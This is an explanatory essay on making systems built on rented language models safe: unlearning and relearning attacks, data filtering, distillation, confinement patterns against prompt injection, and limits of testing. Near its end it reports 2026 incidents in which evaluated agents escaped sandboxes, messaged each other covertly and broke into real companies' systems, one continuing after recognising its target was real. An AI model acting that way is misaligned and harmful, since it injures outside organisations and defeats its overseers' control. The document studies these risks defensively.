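Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer assembles a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, describe the basic method as a search for the weights that minimise

−(average loss on the forget set) + λ × (average loss on the retain set)

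The loss is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Ordinary training reduces the loss. Here the minus sign makes training increase it on the forget set, so each adjustment of the weights makes the model worse at those answers. The second term pulls the model back towards its old performance on everything else, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Other methods change the first term. One trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next word when it reads text from the forget set. Another, RMU, targets the model's internal activations rather than its answers, pushing them in a random direction whenever the model processes such text, which disrupts the computation that follows.

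Forgetting and retention are hard to balance. Yang and colleagues found that the training loss improved steadily throughout a run, while the combination of forgetting and retention improved at first and then worsened, so a developer can't tell from the loss when to stop. In their example, finding good settings took up to seven rounds of tuning, and a change of model or data required another six.

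Unlearning also fits the retailer's problem badly. These methods delete a small part of what a model has learned and keep the rest, so somebody has to specify what to delete, in a "forget set". That is possible for malware, but the retailer would ideally delete everything unrelated to parcels, and nobody can compile a forget set that broad.

### Retraining on half-forgotten facts

If researchers test unlearning by retraining a model on the same facts it was supposed to forget, the retraining may just teach it those facts again. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger took sets of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Because knowing the year of one event doesn't help the model guess the year of another, any improvement on the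 last fifth had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

They did this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three unlearning methods. For facts from pretraining, the retrained models recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three methods, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. Stronger unlearning did not help much. With one method, retraining recovered the forgotten years even when unlearning had made the model's other knowledge collapse.

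The figure of 88 per cent slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing alone would score about 25 per cent. If the original model scored 65 per cent, a recovery of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 57. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores leaves 32 points out of 40, so about 80 per cent of the knowledge would have survived.

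Deeb and Roger also invented names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them and then applied unlearning. For two of the three methods, recovery after retraining was below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31 per cent after the same retraining, so with the same correction these two methods seem to have removed nearly everything. Facts learned in a late round of fine-tuning are apparently much easier to delete than facts from pretraining. This would help a company that had trained its assistant on private customer data by mistake. However, a researcher who tests an unlearning method on recently taught facts will probably overrate the method.

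The test covers facts, not skills. Programming can't be divided into independent parts, so the test can't establish whether a model has lost the ability to write code. It can also miss hidden facts if the unlearning hid each one in a different way.

### Why the knowledge returns, and sturdier methods

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why retraining can undo unlearning. A model's activations on a text can be represented as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Across many texts, these points vary mostly along a few directions. The team found that unlearning mainly shifts the activations along these dominant directions, and that retraining moves them back. In many of these directions, retraining reversed more than 90 per cent of the change.

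They also derived an approximate formula. After T steps of retraining, the share of the change that has been undone along a direction with variance σ² is about

1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where c is a constant. Take a dominant direction in which retraining has undone 90 per cent of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps undoes only about 2 per cent. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear, so the formula is a guide and not a guarantee, but it suggests a remedy. The developer should make the unlearning act along the minor directions, where an attacker needs far more steps to reverse it.

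Xiao and colleagues tested this with Deeb and Roger's procedure on Llama 3.1. Two of their three sets of questions come from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that is related to weapons and cyberattacks but harmless in itself. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing gives about 25:

| Questions | Original model | RMU | RMU, then retraining | Strongest combination | Strongest combination, then retraining |
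|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (WMDP) | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology (WMDP) | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The strongest combination also did little damage to the model's other abilities. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 65.1 to 64.7 after the cyber unlearning, whereas RMU lowered it to 52.8.

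Most of this improvement comes from an older technique in the combination, which removes the dominant directions from each update of the weights. On the cyber questions, it lowered the score after retraining from 55.8 to 37.2, and the new method lowered it further to 31.6. Adding the new method to RMU alone hardly changed the score. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare their models with one that had never learned the material, and they leave jailbreaks for later work. Still, scores this close to guessing are a large improvement over 2024.

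*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to toxic language. The researchers train a model until a small classifier can no longer distinguish its internal activations on toxic text from those on harmless text. They report that the effect withstands retraining that undoes other methods, but they tested only GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the retraining was light, with ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones.

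The broader literature gives less reason for optimism. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work up to the middle of 2026 and concluded that none of the families of methods it examined makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. It argues that hazardous knowledge and backdoors require this equivalence. Many products don't need such a strict standard. A shop could accept some remaining knowledge if an expert would need weeks to recover it, but it would want some evidence that recovery is that hard.

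### Leaving the subject out of the training data

A developer can avoid having to delete knowledge from a model by leaving the subject out of its training data. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. Their filter first searched every document for suspicious terms. One version removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In another, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation for training.

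The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects and much worse on biological threats. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by retraining them on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps, they were still well behind the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

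O'Brien and colleagues caution that the number of retraining steps is a weak barrier, because someone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think the data needed for retraining may be a better barrier. The texts and questions they used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering fails when the information arrives in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did badly without the summaries but well when given the relevant one, because they could still read and reason. An assistant with a search tool could therefore look up what its developer had kept out of the training data. This matters less when the information is easy to find, since a person could use the same search tool without the assistant, and more when the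 model has to combine scattered pieces of information.

An extra safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the summaries. But no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the summaries.

Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for dispositions. Other teams found that models trained on data without toxic text sometimes resisted attacks less well than ordinary models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents can't learn the facts, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any specialised knowledge. If they are right, a developer can use filtering to remove knowledge of virology but will need another way to deal with a tendency to deceive. Their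 own evidence covers only one subject and comes from exam-style tests of models that performed well below the best of their size.

### Keeping the subject in one part of the network

How well a filter works depends on the quality of its labels. Labelling hundreds of millions of documents is expensive, and dangerous passages often sit inside otherwise harmless texts. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strict filter discards useful material, while a loose one lets some hazardous material through. It cites a precision of 44 per cent for the classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, so more than half of what the classifier flagged was harmless.

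Their alternative is to let the model learn the subject, but only in a part of the network that the developer can later switch off. Before training, they reserve a small share of each layer for it. Texts clearly about the subject change only the reserved part. For some of the texts clearly about something else, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All remaining texts train the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

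The team trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and removed biology from it. They then measured how much retraining on biology it took to reach the level of a model with no filtering:

- after RMU, 50 steps, or 13 million tokens;
- with biology articles left out of the training data, 325 steps, or 85 million tokens;
- with medicine, chemistry and environmental articles left out as well, 350 steps, or 92 million tokens;
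- with biology confined to the reserved part and deleted, also 350 steps.

The new method did as well on the removal test as never training the model on biology. The original training text contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. To restore the capability, an attacker would have to supply about two thirds of that amount, compared with a tenth of it after RMU.

The method also copes with labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, the team left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. The finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. Once the reserved part has started to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that part too. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in bigger models, though the largest in this comparison had just 64 million parameters.

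Shilov and colleagues tested tiny models and measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could help anyone do harm. The method needs about 5 per cent more computation than ordinary training. The researchers also expect it to fail, as filtering does, when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

### Distilling into a fresh model

Filtering and localisation both require a new training run with labelled data. Lee and colleagues found a method that uses an existing model and very few labels. In the Korean experiment, they also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean as slowly as the English-only model did. It had started with no knowledge of Korean, and the outputs it copied contained none.

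They then replaced the English-only teacher with an ordinary model that had undergone unlearning, the situation a real developer would face. Unlearning suppresses the skill in the teacher's outputs, and the student is trained only on those outputs. The students resisted retraining far better than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The student's robustness depends on the quality of the teacher, however. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU had left the teacher with only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and some remaining skill at multiplication, and its student was the least robust.

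Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training any new model. To save computation, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

student's weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the student is identical to the teacher and keeps the hidden skill. As α approaches 1, almost nothing of the old weights is left. Between these extremes, a higher α makes the removal more robust but requires more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01 per cent of the data. The method did less well on Gemma 2, a ready-made model with 2 billion parameters. The model became more resistant to relearning the WMDP material but lost nearly 5 per cent on a test of general knowledge, and some other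 methods did about as well. The team attributes this to distilling on very little text.

Distillation can pass on traits that aren't visible in the teacher's outputs. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists, also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no visible connection with them. Traits as serious as misalignment could pass in the same way, even after the team had screened the data for suspicious content. Betley and colleagues' experiment with number lists from an "evil" GPT-4o, described earlier, was of the same type.

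This happened only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explain it with the mathematical result that, if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on almost any data, also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. Training on the numbers therefore has this effect only when the student shares the teacher's internal layout.

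The condition fits Lee's findings, because a student with random weights shares no starting point with its teacher. It is also a reason for some caution about the version that takes less compute, in which the student keeps part of the teacher's weights, although Lee and colleagues didn't test for traits of this kind. For a company, the practical lesson is to choose a student from a different model family than the teacher, and not to assume that data is harmless because it looks harmless.

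### Building a narrow model on purpose

The retailer might prefer a model that can only do its one job. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies two obstacles to building one.

Some narrow skills are hard to learn from narrow data. In one artificial task, complicated skills were made to depend on simpler ones. Networks that saw examples of all the skills learned the simple ones first and then combined them, so the broad training served as a curriculum. Networks that saw only the complicated skill learned it far more slowly or not at all. Answering a complaint about a lost parcel is probably a similar skill. It depends on grammar, arithmetic with dates and some sense of what annoys people, and a few thousand parcel chats won't teach all of that to a model trained from scratch.

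The other obstacle arises in pruning, where a developer tries to extract a narrow skill from a general network by deleting the neurons the skill doesn't use. Many neurons serve several skills, because ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills separate. A developer who wants a customer service model may therefore damage that skill by deleting neurons used for programming, or preserve some programming ability by keeping neurons used for customer service. Michaud and colleagues reduced the overlap with additional training that concentrated the wanted skill in fewer neurons. Even without a clean separation, pruning followed by retraining could produce a better small model than distillation did.

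"Better" here means better performance on the wanted task. The two methods differ in what else they may leave in the model. A pruned network is still made of the old weights, so the removal test applies to it as much as to an unlearned network. A freshly initialised student has only what it learned from the teacher's outputs.

How much unneeded capability the retailer can avoid therefore depends on the job. Sorting messages into five folders needs little general ability, so a small classifier trained on a frontier model's decisions could do it without having any malware skill that someone could recover. The delivery assistant has to write fluently to strangers, so it will need a model with some sort of broad pretraining. The retailer could choose a small one, which would still have unneeded abilities, but weaker ones.

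### Who can use these methods

Only the company that pretrains a model can filter its training data or confine knowledge of a subject to one part of the network. Everyone who later builds on or uses the model inherits those decisions.

A company that downloads a model's weights can apply unlearning, prune the network or distil it into a new one. It needs a list of what to delete, staff who can tune the process and, for thorough distillation, a large part of the computation needed to train a new model. It may also take on legal duties as the maker of a modified model.

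The retailer can't do any of this to the model it rents. A fine-tuning service normally lets customers supply answers for the model to imitate, but doesn't let them train the model away from an answer or access the activations that RMU and its successors work on. The retailer can add refusals to its training examples, but this suppresses a capability without removing it. Otherwise, it can train its own small model for a simple job, or look for a supplier that has already removed the worst capabilities from its model.

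Suppliers have mixed incentives to remove a capability. The retailer has no use for programming, but many of the same model's other customers pay for it, and the skills needed to write malware overlap heavily with those needed to write other software. Localisation could ease this conflict. Shilov and colleagues note that one training run yields two models, with and without the reserved part, and that the developer could sell the full version only to vetted customers. Their findings on this are still early and come from very small models.

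How much removal matters also depends on who has the weights. Customers using the delivery assistant can send it messages but can't retrain it, so resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining doesn't directly protect the retailer from them. Anyone can retrain a model with published weights, so a safeguard that 50 steps of retraining can undo offers very little protection.

Removal still has some value behind an API, because the retailer's own fine-tuning can also bring back a suppressed capability. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, without trying to restore anything. The suppressed biology knowledge quickly came back in the models that relied on circuit breaking, but not in the filtered models, which had little of it to restore. A retailer that plans to fine-tune therefore has a reason to prefer a model whose maker left the dangerous material out of the training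 data.

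## Limiting what the system can output and do

A shop that rents its model can't delete anything from it, but the shop does decide who reads the model's output, which programs act on it and what gets thrown away. It can therefore block the consequences of a dangerous capability without removing the capability, which is the option that premise 5 leaves out.

This reply is hard to answer because it is compatible with the first four premises. If the rest of the system prevents the model's hidden skills from causing harm, the system is low-risk whether or not those skills return.

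### Safety as a property of the system

The idea behind the reply is best known from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. One of their examples is a phishing e-mail that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. The text could come from an ordinary work e-mail, and only the attachment, which the model has no access to, is malicious. A developer could therefore only stop the model from writing phishing e-mails by stopping it from writing e-mails at all. Disinformation raises a similar problem, because people can use a model to write true statements and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for instance in e-mail scanners.

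This shows only that a well-behaved model can still lead to an unsafe outcome. The retailer needs a different claim, that the outcome can be safe even when the model is dangerous. Both claims fit the idea that safety depends on context, but the essay argues mainly for the first. The retailer's task is easier in one respect, because the retailer builds the model's context, whereas a phisher hides the context from the model. Jeffrey Snover's blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* argues directly for the second claim. Snover writes that if a system can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", it doesn't matter how smart the model inside is.

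Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim more than the title suggests. They are writing mainly about misuse, and think the argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model will process. They also grant exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers therefore block all nudes, which inconveniences their customers much less than blocking all e-mails would.

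In a short reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) objects to the blanket statement. He argues that some safety measures make most sense in the model and others in the system, and that the right place must be judged case by case. The two positions are close, since the original essay allows exceptions.

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM take a position in between. They say that how a model is used decides which risks matter. For example, a model that sometimes summarises wrongly may be low-risk for film reviews and high-risk for legal contracts. But they also say that the model's own risks remain inherent to it when a company adds guardrails or changes the use. They think someone should record those risks once, with the model, so that each company that builds on it can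 work out which ones its own product lets through.

A more serious objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor write as though people set the context and the model stays inside it. That was a fair assumption about the chatbots of early 2024, but an agent that can run programs may change its context, for example by gaining access that nobody gave it. How much this weakens the reply depends on how much the system lets the model do.

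### The retailer's product in three versions

The first version is a router, which works like the sorter with five folders but has 12 departments. Ordinary code forwards each message to the department given in the model's output, or to a member of staff if the output isn't on the list. Each output carries at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information.

The model can write malware but has practically no way to output it through this system. In theory, a customer who could see which department received each of his messages might get the model to encode a program in its choices of department. A program of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take about 4,500 messages, whereas a badly guarded chatbot could give him the same program in a minute.

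A small output can still do harm, as with the hiring filter, which needs only the word "reject". The router's remaining risks are wrong and biased routing. If the model understands some dialects less well, the customers who write in them will wait longer for an answer. If it contains a backdoor, a trigger phrase could send a message to whichever department pays out with the fewest questions. A model with a hostile disposition could misroute messages on purpose. But it couldn't do anything else, so the damage has a ceiling:

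total harm ≤ number of messages × harm from the worst wrong department

If the retailer gets a million messages a year and staff need five minutes to redirect a misrouted one, a model that got every message wrong would waste about 83,000 hours of their time a year, though staff would notice the problem on the first morning. The worst case is more serious for a message about a battery that has caught fire, which might sit in the marketing department for a week. The retailer can reduce this risk with a rule that copies any message containing words such as "fire" or "injured" to the product safety team, whatever the model answers. Because there are only 12 possible answers, the retailer can also easily count the errors for each department and each group of customers.

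In the second version, the model writes the reply. If it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 300-token reply can take up to 10^1,500 different forms, so nobody can check them all and remove the bad ones. This version therefore brings back every inherited risk that works through words, including malware, an invented returns rule, a ruder tone towards some customers, and advice like that of the Kumma bear. The retailer can still use prompts and filters, which make bad replies rarer but don't limit the harm from one that gets through.

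*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses almost the same product, a furniture retailer's chatbot, and describes two ways its replies could cause harm. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting in a malicious prompt, which makes the chatbot reply with a link or image that sends the customer's data to an outside site. Or a user might get the chatbot to say something ridiculous and publish a screenshot. The retailer can largely prevent the first harm in code by showing replies as plain text, with links only to its own pages, but it has no similar fix for the second.

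Words usually do harm only when a person believes or acts on them, so the second version has some protection. An adult who gets a strange answer about a parcel will probably just be annoyed. The third version, which can issue refunds and send e-mail, lacks this protection because its output takes effect before anyone reads it.

Refunds are easier to limit. Besides the €50 limit, code outside the model can enforce one refund per order and a maximum total of €2,000 a day. If staff review the list of refunds every morning, the retailer can't lose more than €2,000 before they see it. But the caps don't prevent bias. The model may be quicker to refund customers who write in a certain way, and the retailer will find this only if it compares refunds across groups.

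The harm an e-mail tool can do has no built-in limit, because the tool sends free text in the retailer's name, possibly to anyone. If the assistant also reads incoming mail, any stranger can try to plant instructions in it, and an assistant with access to customer records could then send those records out. The tool would also let the assistant carry out, with real effects, the kind of harmful choices that Anthropic observed in its simulated company mailbox. The retailer can limit the harm by letting the assistant write only to the address on the customer's own account, and only by filling in templates, but these restrictions make the e-mail tool nearly as limited as the router.

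### Parts of unknown provenance in medical devices

IEC 62304 is a standard that lets makers of medical devices build in off-the-shelf software. It classes such software as "software of unknown provenance" if it was not developed for the device or lacks adequate development records. A rented language model fits this description well.

The standard sorts software by the harm it could contribute to. Class C covers software that could lead to death or serious injury, class B software that could lead to a lesser injury, and class A software that poses no unacceptable risk. An amendment, published in Europe as CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015), made this classification risk-based. The manufacturer now takes into account any safeguards outside the software, but has to assume that the software itself will fail. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, stresses that this assumption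 applies only to choosing the class, and that manufacturers can use realistic probabilities in the rest of their risk analysis. The retailer can likewise assume that its model does the worst it can, and then check what the rest of the system would let through.

MedDeviceGuide's trade guide *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Lifecycle* gives the example of a motorised surgical tool. Software controls the motor's speed, but a separate electrical limiter keeps it below a dangerous speed whatever the software commands. The limiter could justify lowering the software's safety class, which determines how much checking it needs, from C to B or A. The guide also says that a bought-in component takes on the safety class of the system that contains it, so inheritance runs in the opposite direction from premise 1.

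The precedent has strict conditions. According to the Johner Institute, a manufacturer needs independent hardware to lower the class of a whole software system. When it relies on keeping parts of the software apart, it must also state how it ensures that the separation works. The institute gives the example of a program that calculates a radiation dose and a second program that checks the result. Their separation is sufficient for arithmetic errors, but not if the first program can pass on a value that crashes the second. The code that checks the router's answers must likewise cope with anything the model might produce, such as a reply a million characters long.

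As with layers of filters, a second check helps only as far as the two fail for different reasons. Suppose each check fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures has a cause that disables both. Then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

If two checks each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures have no common causes, both fail together once in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, both fail about once in 10,000, and improving either check alone will hardly change that. A second language model is therefore a doubtful check on the first, especially if both were built from the same pretrained model and share its weaknesses. A refund cap written in ordinary code fails for different reasons, so it is less likely to fail at the same time as the model.

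The analogy with medical devices is weaker for capable AI agents because engineers separate components mostly to contain faults. A faulty library may crash or miscalculate, but it won't try one route after another around the limiter, as a capable agent might. The current version of IEC 62304 dates from 2015, and the Johner Institute doesn't expect a second edition before 2028 or 2029.

### Confining agents by design

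Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the principle of separation to language-model agents. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees as long as they run on the current class of language models, so they give up some generality. The paper describes six patterns:

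| Pattern | How it confines the agent | What can still go wrong | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It picks the wrong action | The agent can't handle requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of actions before reading outside text | Outside text changes the content of an action, such as the body of an e-mail | The agent can't change course in response to what it finds |
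| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | A malicious document gets the wrong answer for itself | The task has to split up this way |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads outside text, and another reads it but has no tools | Outside text distorts the second model's draft | The first model has to plan without seeing the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | Outside text changes the content of an action | The program has to provide for every case in advance |
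| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes the reply | The message still influences the first step | The reply can't respond to details in the message |

How much usefulness a system loses by adopting a pattern depends on its job. An assistant that organises computer files is immune to instructions hidden in the files if it can only use a fixed list of commands, but it loses most of the loose, natural-language searching that was the reason for using a language model. An e-mail assistant loses little by planning its steps first, since they should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. The furniture chatbot can use a list of permitted requests, but it will then turn away customers whose legitimate requests are too different from those on the list.

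Many companies prefer to have a person confirm each important action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is bearable for someone checking e-mail at a desk but much less so for someone using a voice assistant. Tired people also approve actions they shouldn't, and even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

These patterns mainly protect the agent from other people's text, whereas the five premises concern the model itself. In several of the patterns, the model still writes the plan or the program, so a model with a backdoor or a bad disposition can write a bad one, and the system will carry it out. A fixed list of harmless actions and a cap enforced by ordinary code both limit the system no matter how the model behaves.

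*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) sets out 12 patterns for agent systems, four of them new. One new pattern scans text for known forms of prompt injection before the text reaches the model. The paper rates this as a strong gain in security but a loss in usability, because the scanner will sometimes block harmless text. It recommends combining the scanner with activity logs and a sandbox that restricts the agent's tools. For the retailer, the sandbox matters more than the scanner, because the scanner is another filter and can miss new kinds of attack. The paper also includes limits on how many outgoing calls an agent can make, which would at least slow down an assistant that had started e-mailing strangers.

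### Two boundaries that failed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models, without any human directing them to, got out and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

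The boundary failed at a shared service that the agents could use to install software. The service had limited internet access, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it. They also used it to leave one another messages, although they should have been working separately. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but a flaw in the shared service affected every sandbox that relied on it. This is the common-cause failure that the formula for two checks shows to be a risk. OpenAI now says it has built its network controls so that compromising one service is no longer enough to reach the internet.

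Other safeguards could have caught the agents, but OpenAI wasn't using them in these evaluations. They included the safeguards on its public products and the software that monitors a model's written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Public knowledge of the weeks before that depends largely on OpenAI's own account.

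Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models hadn't needed to escape the test environment, because its machines had a working internet connection after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran it. The only boundary was the prompt, which wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

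The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation, and a malicious software package it had published ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic finds this sequence somewhat encouraging but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

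These tests were unlike the retailer's delivery assistant because the companies had told the models to break into something and had let them run programs, without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found in a later test that the software and system prompt it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The effect is large, but the figure is OpenAI's own, and such a prompt suppresses the behaviour without removing the ability. The result is also weak evidence about a retailer whose own prompt is worse.

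The incidents are evidence against the idea that giving an agent a narrow task limits what it will do. Each agent had to find one hidden piece of information, and when that proved too hard, agents looked for an answer elsewhere. Of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed in their messages, 93 per cent came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents' tools and connections determined how far they could go. A delivery assistant that can't find a parcel with its order-lookup tool has nowhere else to search, unless the retailer has also given it a browser and a way to run code.

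### Where premise 5 fails and where it stands

Premise 5, that a system is reliably low-risk only if someone has removed the risk or verified its absence, is false for the router's hidden capabilities. The retailer can check the code and the list of departments, so it doesn't have to know whether the model can write malware or is disposed to deceive someone. This holds whether "reliably" means for ordinary customers, against a determined attacker, or in a way the retailer can demonstrate. The retailer still has to measure bias and mistakes, because they take effect through the permitted outputs.

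The router passes because it meets four conditions: someone can list everything it can output, the worst item on the list is tolerable, ordinary code enforces the list, and the model has no other connection to the world. A hiring filter fails the second condition. OpenAI's sandboxes failed the fourth, although the company had believed they met it. The fourth condition is much easier to check for a program that accepts only 12 words than for a virtual computer that runs whatever code the model writes. A system that issues refunds under a cap passes as far as the money is concerned.

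Premise 5 holds for an assistant that writes freely to people whom a bad answer could seriously hurt, such as small children. Nothing outside the model identifies harmful paragraphs reliably enough, so somebody has to know what the model will write. The retailer can still argue that the worst likely answer to an adult asking about a parcel would do little damage, but this depends on who the customers are, not on any barrier. The premise is strongest for agents that can run code, browse the web or email anyone, because such an agent can expand what the system is able to do.

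A company can often move a product from the second group to the first by replacing free text with templates and open e-mail with fixed recipients, but each step makes the product less useful. The router is the clearest example of a safe system built around a dangerous model, but it also has the least need for a frontier model. Companies pay for frontier models mainly to get fluent conversation and independent action, which are the hardest features to confine.

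## What tests and proofs can show

A company that can't confine what its product writes or does has to know how the product will behave. Premise 4 of the argument is that a downstream provider can't verify that a suppressed ability won't return. Whether that is true depends on how much a clean test result proves and whether any other method could prove more.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the retailer runs n test conversations and finds nothing wrong. If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper limit of about

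p ≈ 3/n

Medicine has used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember it whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the retailer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 1,000 failures. The true number may also be zero, but the test can't show that. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about more exact intervals, whose lower end stays at zero until a test finds a failure.

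By the same formula, the retailer needs about 3V/k tests without a failure to be confident of at most k failures in V real conversations. If the assistant has a million conversations a year, ruling out more than ten failures takes 300,000 such tests. Ruling out more than three takes a million, as many as the year's real conversations.

Small tests can still be useful when failures are common. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result, meaning a test that finds no failures, should change a tester's beliefs. If the tester thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 100 prompts or once in 200, a clean result on a 520-prompt benchmark cuts the probability of the worse rate from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the two possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result cuts it only to about 44 per cent. Kaur, who works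 at a security company's research lab, concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

All of this assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the retailer's checker catches only half of the invented returns rules, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, using three definitions of failure, the broadest of which includes gibberish. A retailer would need its own definition, because a polite but false answer about refunds might not count as a failure under any of the three.

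### Test conversations and real ones

The 3/n rule requires independent trials that resemble real use, and test conversations often meet neither condition. The retailer might produce its 3,000 conversations by rewording 30 typical complaints 100 times each. If all versions of a complaint succeed or fail together, the retailer has effectively run 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

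Real customers also do things that testers don't think of. Kumma, the talking bear, discussed sexual topics in some conversations that lasted more than ten minutes, so testers might have missed this in a thousand short chats. The retailer can reduce this problem by testing with a random sample of its old customer chats, although people may write differently to a machine than they did to staff.

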